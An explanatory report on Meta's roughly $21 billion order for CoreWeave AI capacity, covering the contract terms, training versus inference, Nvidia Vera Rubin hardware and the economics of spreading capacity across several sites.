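# Why Meta rents AI computing capacity from CoreWeave while building its own data centers

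## Who are Meta and CoreWeave, and what is rented AI capacity?

Meta Platforms owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and develops artificial intelligence (AI) for all of them. This work needs data centers, which are large buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Meta builds its own data centers and also rents computers in other companies' data centers. One of the companies it rents from is CoreWeave, of Livingston, New Jersey, whose main business is running AI computers for customers.

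In October 2025, Meta told investors that it would meet its growing computing needs by building data centers and by signing contracts with outside cloud providers (Meta, 2025). In spring 2026, it expanded both efforts within a week. An update to Meta's *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025), dated March 26, raised the planned investment in the Texas site from $1.5 billion to more than $10 billion. Five days later, Meta committed about $21 billion to renting machines from CoreWeave, a far smaller company, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). CoreWeave did not announce the order until April 9 (CoreWeave, 2026).

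### A buyer that lives on advertising

Meta makes almost all of its money from advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue, or almost 98 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

One job of Meta's computers is therefore to choose what people see. When someone opens Instagram, the system has to pick a few posts and videos from an enormous supply, along with the ads that go between them. AI models estimate how likely that person is to watch each candidate, click on it or buy something, and the candidates with the best scores reach the screen. Better estimates can raise Meta's income because people who like what they see stay longer and so see more ads, and because advertisers pay more for an ad that reaches a likely buyer. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the number of ads shown rose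 by 10 percent and the average price by 14 percent. Together, these increases account for nearly all of the 26 percent growth in advertising revenue. The totals don't show how much of that growth came from better models and how much from a good year for advertisers.

Meta also develops general-purpose models, which write text and answer questions. Its earlier family, Llama, was free for anyone to download. In 2026 the company turned to a new family called Muse. Muse Spark was a recent release when the CoreWeave order became public in April, according to Capacity's *CoreWeave & Meta $21bn deal expands AI infrastructure partnership* (2026), and Muse Wonder followed in October. When Meta (2026) published its third-quarter results, Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", using the industry's term for a model that competes with the best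 in the field. Meta also runs Meta AI, the assistant in its apps, which needs computing time whenever somebody asks it something.

All this requires data centers around the world. El Paso will be Meta's 29th, and the industry calls companies that operate at this scale hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers too, but each also runs a public cloud, meaning that it rents out computers to other businesses. Meta has kept its computers for its own work, though that may change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Meta was building a business to sell its excess computing capacity. A week later Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, reported that Zuckerberg had confirmed the company's interest.

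Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Accountants spread the charge against profit over the years in which the company will use the asset, which is called depreciation, rather than deducting it all when the company pays. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts Meta's capital expenditure for the third quarter of 2026 at $34.9 billion, more than half of the quarter's revenue and up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Meta expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in the whole of 2026. Its capital expenditure figures also include principal payments on finance leases, which are so similar to purchases that accountants treat them as such (Meta, 2026).

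### From mining coins to renting out chips

CoreWeave began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, a side project of commodity traders in New Jersey. The founders mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, according to The Next Web's *Meta commits another $21 billion to CoreWeave* (2026). Their computers earned new coins by doing calculations that helped keep the currency's records. The founders used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images on a screen, which do thousands of simple calculations at the same time.

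When cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, mining stopped being profitable, but the founders still had their GPUs. Machine-learning researchers wanted the same kind of chip, because their models also require vast numbers of simple calculations, and had trouble getting it from ordinary cloud companies. The company took the name CoreWeave in 2019, opened its cloud platform in 2020, and listed its shares on the Nasdaq in March 2025 at a valuation of $23 billion.

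Most of the growth came after 2023, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. "Active power" in the table roughly means the electricity available to machines already in service, in megawatts (MW).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $229 million | $1.9 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Net loss | $594 million | $863 million | $1.2 billion |
| Data centers at year-end | 10 | 32 | 43 |
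| Active power at year-end | about 70 MW | about 360 MW | over 850 MW |

CoreWeave's revenue was $5.13 billion in 2025, about 22 times what it had been two years before. Its losses also grew, though much more slowly, and it has borrowed heavily to pay for its machines.

CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out data centers full of AI chips. Nebius and Crusoe are also neoclouds. Older cloud companies host websites and hospital records as well as AI models, while neoclouds design their machines, networks and software around AI. Most of CoreWeave's customers sign multi-year contracts for a fixed amount of capacity, but customers can also pay as they go.

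CoreWeave says its main competitors are the hyperscalers, several of which are also its customers. Microsoft, which runs one of the world's largest public clouds, accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. So Meta was not the first large technology company to rent from CoreWeave while building its own data centers, and its lack of a public cloud business cannot fully explain why it rents.

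### What lies between a plot of land and a working model

"Capacity" sounds like a single good. In practice it is a stack of four layers, and different companies can supply each of them.

Land and power are the bottom layer of AI capacity. An AI data center needs a site, a connection to the electric grid and enough generation behind that connection. A company that builds its own data centers may have to pay for much of this. In El Paso, Meta has paid for the transmission lines and substations that will connect its campus. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta will pay for ten gas-fired power plants in Louisiana, where it is building a complex named Hyperion.

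The next part is the building, which includes the equipment that distributes electricity and removes heat. AI chips sit close together and run hot, so newer buildings often cool them with liquid. Meta plans to use a closed loop in El Paso that recirculates the same water.

The third layer is the servers, their chips and the network that connects them. This equipment wears out or becomes outdated far sooner than the building that houses it. Meta therefore designed its El Paso data center to hold both ordinary servers and later generations of AI hardware.

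The last part is the operating software, which assigns jobs to machines, detects problems and moves work elsewhere. This is necessary because, with thousands of chips running, some are always failing. CoreWeave wrote its own system, Mission Control, which monitors the machines for early signs of failure so that technicians can repair or replace them before a job stalls.

Meta can get these layers in three ways.

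| Layer | Meta builds | Meta leases a building | Meta rents from a neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Meta secures the site and the grid connection; a utility usually delivers the electricity | The building's owner holds the site; owner and tenant divide the power costs by agreement | The neocloud arranges both, often through a landlord |
| Building | Meta | The building's owner | The neocloud or its landlord |
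| Servers and chips | Meta | Meta | The neocloud |
| Operating software | Meta | Meta | The neocloud |

Real cases don't always fit neatly into one column. El Paso began as a site that Meta was building for itself, but Meta then announced a joint venture there with the investment company BlackRock. Under that plan, Meta will be the first and only tenant, but it will also do much of a landlord's work by managing the construction and looking after the property.

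CoreWeave depends on a chain of suppliers. It has leased or licensed the space for its existing data centers from other companies, and it was only beginning to develop its own, starting with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Utilities deliver the power. Nvidia designs all of CoreWeave's GPUs, and CoreWeave has little choice because its customers' contracts specify Nvidia chips. When Meta rents capacity, CoreWeave finds and pays for the space, power and chips, combines them into a working system and keeps it running, while Meta provides its own models and data.

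A company that rents from a neocloud such as CoreWeave gets machines that are ready to use. If it leased an empty data center instead, it would still have to obtain tens of thousands of scarce chips, install them and employ people who can run them.

### Training and inference

Meta's machines do two kinds of work, and the distinction runs through everything the company builds or rents.

Training is the computation that produces a model. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, billions of them in a large model, that start out arbitrary. Computers run the model on a batch of examples, such as passages of text with the next word hidden, measure how wrong its guesses are, and adjust the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Training a large model means repeating this with new batches for weeks or months on thousands of chips, which split each batch among themselves.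 The chips have to combine their adjustments before they can continue, so one slow chip can delay all the others. CoreWeave offers its customers a tool for finding slow chips.

Inference is the computation that runs a finished model, whose numbers no longer change. When somebody types a question, the computers pass it through the model to produce the first word, or fragment of a word, of the reply. They then pass the question and the reply so far through the model again to produce the next one. Scoring posts and ads for an Instagram feed is also inference. A single request occupies only a small group of chips for a short time, so the work is easy to divide among many places. But a person is waiting for the result, so a delay of a fraction of a second matters more than it does in training. CoreWeave therefore uses smaller sites near its customers for inference and larger sites for training.

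Training and inference also grow differently. A company decides when to train a model and how large to make it, but the amount of inference depends on how many people use the model and how much they ask of it. A model added to Meta's apps can have a very large number of users soon after launch.

The machines used for training and inference overlap a good deal, however. CoreWeave advertises that customers can move capacity in its data centers from one to the other. CoreWeave has a commercial interest in saying so, but Meta made a similar point about El Paso. It wrote that the needs of both were still changing and that the design had to leave room for what the company might learn later. An owner can choose a data center's location and network to favor one kind of work without ruling out the other.

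### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

A watt measures how fast a machine uses energy, and a gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts. Companies describe a data center by the power it can draw because that limits how many machines can run there at once. The limit also lasts longer than the chips, which an owner may replace several times over the life of a building. A count of chips would mean something different after each replacement.

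Hyperion's ten gas plants will have a capacity of 7.5 gigawatts, which Fortune equated with the needs of more than 5 million homes. At that rate, one gigawatt would serve roughly 670,000 homes.

The gigawatt is a rough measure of computing capacity. Some of a site's power goes to cooling and other overhead, which engineers track with power usage effectiveness, the total power the site draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. A site that draws one gigawatt with a ratio of 1.25 has 800 megawatts for computing. Newer chips also tend to do more calculations with the same electricity, so two sites that draw the same power can differ widely in how much computing they do.

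Companies also quote gigawatts for sites at very different stages. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about 3.1 gigawatts under contract, but only a little over 850 megawatts of that was active. El Paso's one gigawatt is the size of the finished campus, which Meta expects to come online in 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026). The finished campus would have more capacity than all 43 data centers CoreWeave was running at the end of 2025, but those were already in use.

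## What did Meta agree to buy from CoreWeave?

Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave about $21 billion to use AI computers into 2032, provided CoreWeave delivers them and keeps them running. Meta is buying reserved capacity, meaning a fixed amount of a specified type of equipment that no other customer can use while the order lasts.

The order form for this purchase is not public, but CoreWeave summarized the order in one paragraph of its April filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. CoreWeave also publicly filed the general agreement that covers the order, its *Master Services Agreement*, with many of the numbers blacked out.

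### Two purchases in one figure

The $21 billion covers two purchases, according to CoreWeave's filing, though news outlets mostly treated it as the price of one new contract. Part of the money is for new computing capacity, which Meta can use through December 20, 2032. The rest is for capacity that Meta already had an option to add to a previous order and can use through April 10, 2032.

An option lets a customer buy more later without obliging it to. Meta has now exercised its option, so the whole $21 billion is a new commitment, but only part of it falls under the new order form. CoreWeave did not identify the previous order. StorageNewsletter took it to be the one dated September 25, 2025, which is very likely correct because that order included an option to expand.

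The division could affect which equipment Meta receives. The September order was for Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025). These are one generation older than the Nvidia Vera Rubin systems that CoreWeave advertised in April. If the option covers the same equipment as the rest of the September order, all the Vera Rubin systems will come from the new order. The price could differ too, because a customer may fix the price of optional capacity when it obtains the option. CoreWeave has not said how the two parts compare in equipment or price.

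### From the 2023 agreement to the 2026 order

The new order form relies on a master services agreement, a standing contract in which two companies settle matters such as payment, security and liability once. Each purchase then needs only a shorter order form that fixes the capacity, period and price. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, signed the agreement on December 8, 2023, and Kevin Salvadori, a Meta vice president in charge of infrastructure supply, signed it two days later. The agreement did not commit Meta to buying any particular amount, and it stays in force until the last order under it has ended.

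| Date | Step | Meta's commitment | End of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2023 | Master services agreement | None by itself | When the last order ends |
| September 25, 2025 | Order form with an option to expand | Up to about $14.2 billion | December 14, 2031 |
| March 31, 2026 | New order form | Part of about $21 billion | December 20, 2032 |
| Reported with the March 2026 order | Use of an option under a previous order | The rest of the $21 billion | April 10, 2032 |

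The $21 billion is in addition to the September order, Singh (2026) reported for Reuters in *Meta, CoreWeave deepen AI cloud partnership with fresh $21 billion deal*. The two orders total $35.2 billion. CoreWeave put its contracts with Meta at $35 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026).

That total is approximate. The $14.2 billion in it is a maximum, so Meta may pay less, but the total also leaves out Meta's purchases before September 2025. When CoreWeave announced the September order, Intrator told Bloomberg that Meta had liked CoreWeave's infrastructure "in earlier contracts". StorageNewsletter called the 2026 order the second under the 2023 agreement, but it may have been counting only the orders that CoreWeave had disclosed.

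Meta may have placed other orders in early 2026. In May, on CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Intrator said the company had signed "multiple new orders with Meta" during the first quarter, including the $21 billion agreement. He may have been counting the two parts of that agreement separately, or CoreWeave may have signed smaller orders that it never announced.

### Delivery, downtime and delay

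Meta's commitment depends on what CoreWeave described in April as "delivery and availability of service requirements". Delivery means having the machines ready for Meta to use, and availability is the share of time they work. The main text of the 2023 agreement contains no delivery dates or availability targets. Delivery dates would normally be in the order forms. The service levels are in Exhibit H, but the public copy gives only the exhibit's title.

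The agreement lets CoreWeave take the service down for up to 48 hours each quarter for maintenance, and also for shorter planned periods and emergencies, without owing Meta damages. The quarterly windows could total 192 hours a year, or about 2 percent of the time. CoreWeave must warn Meta before each quarterly window, but the required notice period is blacked out.

For other downtime, cloud companies often give credits that reduce the customer's bill. The main text of the agreement has no rule on credits, but there is good evidence that Meta can pay less when the machines are down. In March 2026, CoreWeave took out an $8.5 billion loan secured by its business with Meta, and the credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS assessed the arrangement. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, a 2026 blog post, quotes the agency's published reasoning (CRWV is CoreWeave's stock symbol). The customer pays less if availability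 falls below certain thresholds. The agency considered these thresholds "highly achievable" for CoreWeave and judged that the company had a fairly comfortable allowance of downtime before any deductions would begin.

The blog recommends betting against CoreWeave's shares and some of its bonds, so its author has no obvious reason to quote a passage that favors the company. But the agency was assessing the business behind the loan, and the thresholds in the new order may differ.

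Late delivery can also reduce what a customer pays. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report, lists three things that could lower its income from signed contracts: credits for poor availability, delivery delays, and reserved capacity that CoreWeave has the right to resell. The list covers all customers, and CoreWeave did not say which items apply to Meta.

The effect of a delay would depend on whether the end date moves with the start date. Suppose CoreWeave planned to rent a group of machines to Meta for 60 months but delivered them six months late. If the end date stayed the same, Meta would have the machines for 54 months, and CoreWeave would lose a tenth of the expected fees. If the end date also moved by six months, CoreWeave would still receive the full amount, but later. Any rule that applies to Meta is in the unpublished orders.

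Contracts usually treat delays caused by events outside a company's reasonable control separately, as force majeure. The 2023 agreement lists floods, strikes, acts of government and a regional shortage of adequate power, which matters to CoreWeave because it needs so much electricity. The list does not include a landlord finishing a building late, although CoreWeave has leased most of its space from others. Because the list gives only examples, the companies could disagree about whether such a delay counts.

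If an event of this kind lasts long enough, Meta can leave without penalty and recover any prepaid fees. If Meta stays, it can stop paying for the missing service after a certain period. CoreWeave redacted the length of both periods. The wording implies that Meta would at first have to keep paying for machines it could not use, unless the order form has a different rule.

Meta would also have trouble recovering its wider losses. If the service does not work as CoreWeave's documentation describes, Meta's remedy is to terminate and get back its prepaid fees. Neither company can normally claim lost profits or the extra cost of buying a replacement. The agreement also sets a general limit on damages, but the amount is blacked out, as is one sentence in the list of exceptions.

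### How firmly is Meta bound?

Morningstar analyst Luke Yang described neoclouds' deals with large customers as "take-or-pay" in an interview for *Tens of billions in days* (Estrada, 2026). Under such contracts, customers pay for what they reserve whether or not they use it.

The 2023 agreement doesn't let Meta cancel if it needs less computing than it expected or if better chips come out. Meta also can't withhold a payment because it believes CoreWeave owes it money. If Meta repeatedly fails to pay, CoreWeave can end the agreement without giving it another chance, though the number of missed payments required is blacked out.

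Either company can terminate for cause if the other enters insolvency proceedings or commits a serious breach and fails to correct it in time. CoreWeave blacked out the time allowed for correction. If Meta terminates for cause, it recovers any fees it has paid for the remaining period. If CoreWeave does, Meta owes all the remaining fees on all of its orders, less whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the machines or renting them to somebody else.

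To use invented figures, suppose Meta was paying $100 million a month and CoreWeave terminated for nonpayment with 36 months left. Meta would owe $3.6 billion. If CoreWeave then rented the same machines to another customer for $70 million a month for those 36 months, it would subtract $2.52 billion, and Meta would still owe $1.08 billion. How much Meta owed would therefore depend heavily on the rental market for used machines at the time. If demand for AI computing had collapsed, Meta would have the strongest reason to leave, but CoreWeave would also find it hardest to rent out the machines, so Meta would owe close to the full amount.

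Meta has much less at risk before delivery. It expects to pay $21 billion if CoreWeave supplies everything on acceptable terms, but it would not owe the full sum if some machines never arrived. The companies can also change an order by agreement, and CoreWeave wrote only that Meta had "initially committed" to the amount.

The unpublished order forms leave some doubt about all of this because they override the 2023 agreement wherever the two conflict. An order could give Meta a right to end its commitment that the general terms lack. But in its April filing, CoreWeave mentioned termination only for cause, and a broad right for Meta to cancel would have been an important omission.

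### Transferring and reselling the capacity

Neither company can transfer its side of the agreement without the other's consent, and neither may refuse unreasonably. If CoreWeave wants to move an order into an affiliated company to finance the order, Meta can't reasonably refuse as long as the affiliate passes Meta's usual checks on suppliers. CoreWeave needs this freedom because it borrows through subsidiaries, using customers' contracts as security.

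Meta can also end the agreement, after giving notice, if one of its direct competitors buys CoreWeave. CoreWeave has the same right if one of its own competitors buys Meta. The notice period is blacked out.

Resale matters more because Meta is interested in selling its spare computing capacity. Under the 2023 agreement, Meta may use the service only for its own business operations, and it needs CoreWeave's written approval to rent the service out or transfer its rights. Meta's subsidiaries count as part of the customer, so they can use the machines too. Meta could probably also charge people to use an AI model that runs on the machines, since it would be selling its own product, though the agreement does not address that case directly. To rent the machines themselves to another company, Meta would need approval or an order form with a different rule.

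### Where the 2027 start date comes from

News outlets reported that the $21 billion deal would run from 2027 to 2032. CoreWeave gave only the end date, December 2032, in its announcement, and its April filing has no start date for either part of the purchase.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta says it will spend an additional $21B on CoreWeave’s AI infrastructure* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, attributes the 2027 start date to Meta. Singh and Bloomberg reported the deal the same day but gave only the end date. Four days later, Estrada gave the same dates as SiliconANGLE while describing CoreWeave's announcement, which had not included them. The 2027 start date therefore appears to come from a statement Meta made to the press, not from CoreWeave or a published contract.

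It does fit with what CoreWeave told investors on its May call. Intrator said the commitments signed in the first quarter would mostly count toward the company's 2027 targets. He also said all the contracts in its backlog, meaning signed business it had not yet delivered, were already online or should begin to come online by the end of 2027. Nitin Agrawal, the chief financial officer, said contracts for new capacity averaged about five years.

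Counting back five years from the two end dates gives start dates of April 2027 for the optional capacity and December 2027 for the new capacity. These are estimates, since Meta's contract may not be of average length. If the period were six years, the new capacity would start in December 2026. CoreWeave may also deliver the machines in groups over many months, in which case no single date would describe the start well.

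### What the companies have not disclosed

The 2023 agreement helps explain why so much is missing. Under it, the terms and prices in an order form are CoreWeave's confidential information. CoreWeave also promised not to issue press releases about Meta or the agreement, so it presumably had Meta's permission for the April announcement.

Neither company has disclosed how many megawatts or chips the $21 billion will pay for, or how much Meta will pay each year. Meta's payments will probably rise as more machines come into service, so dividing the total evenly over the period would give a misleading figure for any one year.

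The sites are also unknown, though CoreWeave has said there will be several. Proximo's *CoreWeave Data Center Portfolio (Dalton, Chester, Ellendale 2 and 3)* lists four data centers that the $8.5 billion loan is helping to finance: one in Dalton, one in Chester and two in Ellendale. Because Meta's business secures the loan, some or all of those sites probably serve Meta. But the loan closed on March 30, the day before Meta signed the new order, so the machines there may be part of earlier purchases.

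The same loan can be used to make a rough guess at how the $21 billion divides between the new capacity and the option. The Meta contracts backing the loan are worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). At that point, CoreWeave had disclosed only the September order, worth up to $14.2 billion, so the lenders were counting at least $4.8 billion of other business with Meta. If all of that was the option, it would account for roughly $5 billion of the $21 billion, and the new capacity for about $16 billion. But the extra amount could also have come from an older Meta contract or an unannounced order, in which case the loan could not be used to estimate the split.

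## Why does the contract stress inference, several sites and Vera Rubin chips?

CoreWeave did not disclose the size of Meta's order. In April it announced that Meta would use the machines for inference, that they would be in multiple locations, and that they would include some of the first systems built on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's chip generation after Blackwell.

Several sites and Vera Rubin chips both suit inference. Inference is far easier to divide among separate sites than a large training run, and it often depends on memory speed, which Vera Rubin improves. But the same machines can also train models, and CoreWeave may have needed several sites for an order this large whatever Meta planned to run there.

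### Is the capacity only for inference?

CoreWeave uses the word "inference" once in its announcement, in the subheading, which describes Meta's plan to "scale inference workloads". The main text refers to Meta's "development and deployment of AI". Deployment is mostly inference, but development normally includes training.

News outlets disagreed about whether the contract covers training. w.media's *CoreWeave and Meta expand US$ 21 billion AI cloud deal* (2026) said the press release described a plan to support both training and inference, but the release never mentions training. The Next Web reported that the contract was for inference rather than training, a stronger claim than CoreWeave made. It reasoned that Meta gives its Llama models away, so the expensive training is largely over before Meta signs a cloud contract. That doesn't follow, because Meta has to train each new model whether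 or not other people can download it. Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that work had already begun on models larger than Muse Wonder.

The equipment suits both training and inference. In a technical description of its Vera Rubin network, CoreWeave wrote that thousands of GPUs can "train and serve as one system". The 2023 agreement limits Meta's use to its own business operations, which would include training. Unless the unpublished order form sets a narrower limit, Meta can probably do either, and "inference" describes its main plan in April 2026 rather than a restriction.

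Some work also involves both training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the computers adjust the model toward those that scored well. Producing the attempts is the same computation as answering a user, so Meta could do that part of its training on machines it had rented for inference.

### How a model answers a question

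Software first breaks the user's prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The computers then pass all the tokens through the model together, a stage called prefill. Prefill keeps the chips' calculating circuits busy because they can work on thousands of tokens at once.

During prefill, every layer of the model also calculates two lists of numbers for each token, known as its key and value, which the layer uses when it processes later tokens. The machine stores these lists in memory as the key-value cache. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

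The model then generates its reply one token at a time, in a stage called decode. For every token, the chip fetches the model's numbers and the conversation's cache from memory, and it does little arithmetic with each number. Decode speed therefore tends to depend more on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second, than on how fast the chip calculates.

A hypothetical example shows how large the difference is. Suppose a model consists of 100 billion numbers, each taking one byte, so it occupies 100 gigabytes (GB). It runs on one Rubin GPU, which has 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes (TB) a second, according to Nvidia. With one-byte numbers, the chip can do up to 17.5 quadrillion calculations a second. A user sends 5,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and the model replies with 500. Each token adds 200 kilobytes to the cache, so the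 prompt's cache takes 1 GB.

Processing one token takes about two calculations for each number in the model. Prefill therefore needs about one quadrillion calculations, which the chip can finish in 57 milliseconds. In decode, the calculations for one token take about 0.01 milliseconds. Fetching 101 GB from memory takes 5.3 milliseconds, roughly 460 times as long, so the calculating circuits are idle for nearly all that time.

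Operators reduce the waste by serving many people at once. The chip fetches the model once and uses it to produce the next token for every conversation, but it still has to fetch each conversation's cache.

| | One conversation | 100 conversations together |
|---|---|---|
| Data fetched for each step | 101 GB | 200 GB |
| Time for each step | 5.3 milliseconds | 10.4 milliseconds |
| Time to write a 500-token reply | 2.6 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
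| Total output of the chip | 190 tokens a second | 9,600 tokens a second |

Each person waits twice as long, but the chip produces 50 times as much text. These figures assume the memory always runs at full speed, so real systems fall short of them.

Memory size limits how far an operator can take this. After loading the model, the chip has 188 GB left, enough for 188 conversations of this length. If each conversation had 100,000 tokens, as could happen when an assistant reads long documents, each cache would take 20 GB and only nine would fit. Operators can move idle caches into the memory of the rack's ordinary processors, and Hashrate Index's *nvidia vera rubin nvl72 specs breakdown* describes another Nvidia system that keeps them on storage drives. Moving a cache back takes time, so this works best when the user has paused.

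### One training run, many separate requests

For the same 100-billion-number model, the adjustments that chips combine after each training batch come to 200 GB, at two bytes each. If the chips were in two distant sites joined by a connection that carries 125 GB a second, sending the adjustments would take 1.6 seconds. If a batch otherwise took five seconds, the exchange would lengthen the run by about a third, unless engineers could overlap it with other work. Larger models also have to be spread over many chips that exchange data many times within each batch, so even the time data takes to travel between cities would seriously slow their training.

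Companies can still train across sites if they pay for the right network. Nvidia said in its account of the Vera Rubin rollout that Google's new cloud systems can connect tens of thousands of Rubin GPUs within one site and nearly a million across several. Nvidia also sells networking equipment for linking sites. So CoreWeave's "multiple locations" do not rule out training, and any one site could run a smaller training job.

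Inference needs no such connection, since each site can hold a complete copy of the model and answer whatever requests reach it.

However, the chips that answer a single request may need very fast links to each other. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many smaller networks. When those networks are on different GPUs, tokens have to move between GPUs constantly. These transfers work best inside one rack, which is a large part of the reason to use Vera Rubin.

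### What several sites can improve

CoreWeave wrote that spreading the capacity across several sites would optimize "performance, resilience, and scalability". It gave no measurements and did not say how many sites it would use.

How much a closer data center improves performance depends on what the user is doing. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip to a data center 3,000 kilometers away takes at least 30 milliseconds. In the example above, the person sharing a chip with 99 others waits 5.2 seconds for the full reply. Moving the data center next to that user would save less than 1 percent of the wait.

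Zuckerberg described a more extreme case in *Muse Wonder*, an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026). He uses Muse, Meta's personal agent, to watch his martial arts training and coach him between rounds. It once took 30 seconds to respond during a 60-second break. Muse was processing video as well as writing, but the delay was about a thousand times the 30-millisecond journey, so faster processing would have helped him far more than a closer data center.

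Distance matters more when the whole task must finish in a fraction of a second, such as when Instagram chooses posts for someone who has just opened the app. It also matters in spoken conversation, where people notice short pauses. An agent may call a model dozens of times to complete one task. If the agent's software ran 3,000 kilometers from the model, 50 calls in a row would add at least 1.5 seconds. Meta could avoid this delay by running both in the same place, wherever the user was.

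Faster machines would also make distance more important. Nvidia offers a companion rack of specialized inference chips, Groq 3 LPX, to generate replies faster. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference*, relayed Nvidia's report that the combined system produced 3,400 tokens a second with a 100,000-token context in a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. At that speed, a 500-token reply would take 0.15 seconds, and 30 milliseconds of network travel would add a fifth to that time. The test used Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, and CoreWeave has not said that Meta's order includes Groq chips.

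Resilience is a stronger reason to use several sites, provided Meta keeps some capacity free. If Meta spreads its work evenly over four equal sites and one loses power, the other three can take over all the work only if each was using no more than 75 percent of its capacity. With two sites, the limit would be 50 percent. More sites therefore let Meta protect itself with fewer idle machines, though it still pays for the idle ones. Users whose site failed would also lose their caches, and another site would have to repeat the prefill, which would take a moment for a short conversation and a second or more for a very long one. Extra sites would not help if a faulty software update reached all of them at once. Meta could also send some requests to its own data centers.

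Scalability may have as much to do with CoreWeave's situation as with Meta's. CoreWeave can add inference capacity wherever it finds power and a finished building, without waiting for one site large enough for the whole order. At the end of 2025 its data centers averaged about 20 megawatts of active power. Nvidia estimates 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, so an average site would hold about 8,000. CoreWeave's newer sites are probably larger, but a $21 billion order would still have been hard to fit into one of them.

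### Inside a Vera Rubin rack

The main Vera Rubin product is a cabinet called the NVL72, after its 72 Rubin GPUs. It also has 36 Vera central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose processors that prepare data, run ordinary software and direct the GPUs. NVLink connections join all 72 GPUs so that software can treat them much like one large chip. A model too big for one GPU's memory can then be spread across several.

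The table combines Nvidia's current specifications with a technical guide's comparisons to the GB300 rack (*Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026). The GB300 is the last rack of the Blackwell generation and the equipment in Meta's September 2025 order.

| | Vera Rubin rack | Compared with a GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating speed for inference, at four-bit precision | 3,600 quadrillion a second | 1.6 to 5 times, depending on the type of calculation (Nvidia's claim) |
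| GPU memory | 20.7 TB | About the same |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 1,400 TB a second | 2.74 times at launch, about 2.4 times on current figures |
| Links between GPUs in the rack | 216 TB a second | 2 times at launch, about 1.7 times on current figures |
| CPU memory | Up to 54 TB | 3 times |
| Connections to other racks | 32.4 TB a second | 2 times |

Two of the comparisons have a second figure because Nvidia lowered its specifications. At launch, each GPU had a memory bandwidth of 22 TB a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and the links in a rack could carry 260 TB a second. The current figures are 13 and 17 percent lower, respectively. Nvidia gives no reason on its specification page, and it was still using the 260 TB figure in July.

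Higher bandwidth is probably Rubin's most useful improvement for inference. A GB300 chip would take about 12.5 milliseconds to fetch the 101 GB in the earlier example, compared with 5.3 for Rubin. GPU memory has hardly grown, so a Rubin chip cannot hold many more conversations at once, but it can process them faster. The larger CPU memory gives operators more room for idle caches, and the connection between CPUs and GPUs is twice as fast, so operators can move a cache back to the GPU sooner.

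The calculating speed in the table is what Nvidia calls a sparse figure, which includes calculations the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. It also applies only to four-bit numbers. These save memory and time, but they are so coarse that engineers have to check that a model still works well with them.

Nvidia's specifications do not list the rack's power draw. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi, puts it at about 190 to 230 kilowatts or more. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 GPUs in a 100-megawatt data center works out at 180 kilowatts a rack. That estimate assumes a site built to Nvidia's own design, with its power-management system.

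That much heat in one cabinet requires liquid cooling. The liquid can enter the rack at 45°C, which is warmer than the outside air in almost any climate, so a data center can cool it with outdoor radiators instead of refrigeration, saving electricity and water. A building with only air cooling could not take these racks without major changes, which leaves CoreWeave fewer sites to choose from.

### How much cheaper will inference be?

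Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin can produce a million tokens for one-tenth of what they cost on Blackwell, and up to ten times as many tokens from the same electricity. Both figures come from a test of the Kimi K2 Thinking model with about 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output per request, and Nvidia warns that the results may change. The test compared Vera Rubin with the GB200, the earlier Blackwell rack, so the improvement over Meta's newer GB300 machines should be smaller.

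Nvidia also projects that training a very large mixture-of-experts model in a month will take a quarter as many GPUs with Vera Rubin as with the GB200. When CoreWeave repeated the claim in June, it wrote "one-fourth fewer GPUs", which would mean a 25% reduction instead of 75%.

In July, Nvidia published a CoreWeave test on real machines in which Vera Rubin, running the model DeepSeek-R1, produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Grace Blackwell rack. This supports Nvidia's claim about electricity, but CoreWeave was promoting a product it sells and worked closely with Nvidia on the system.

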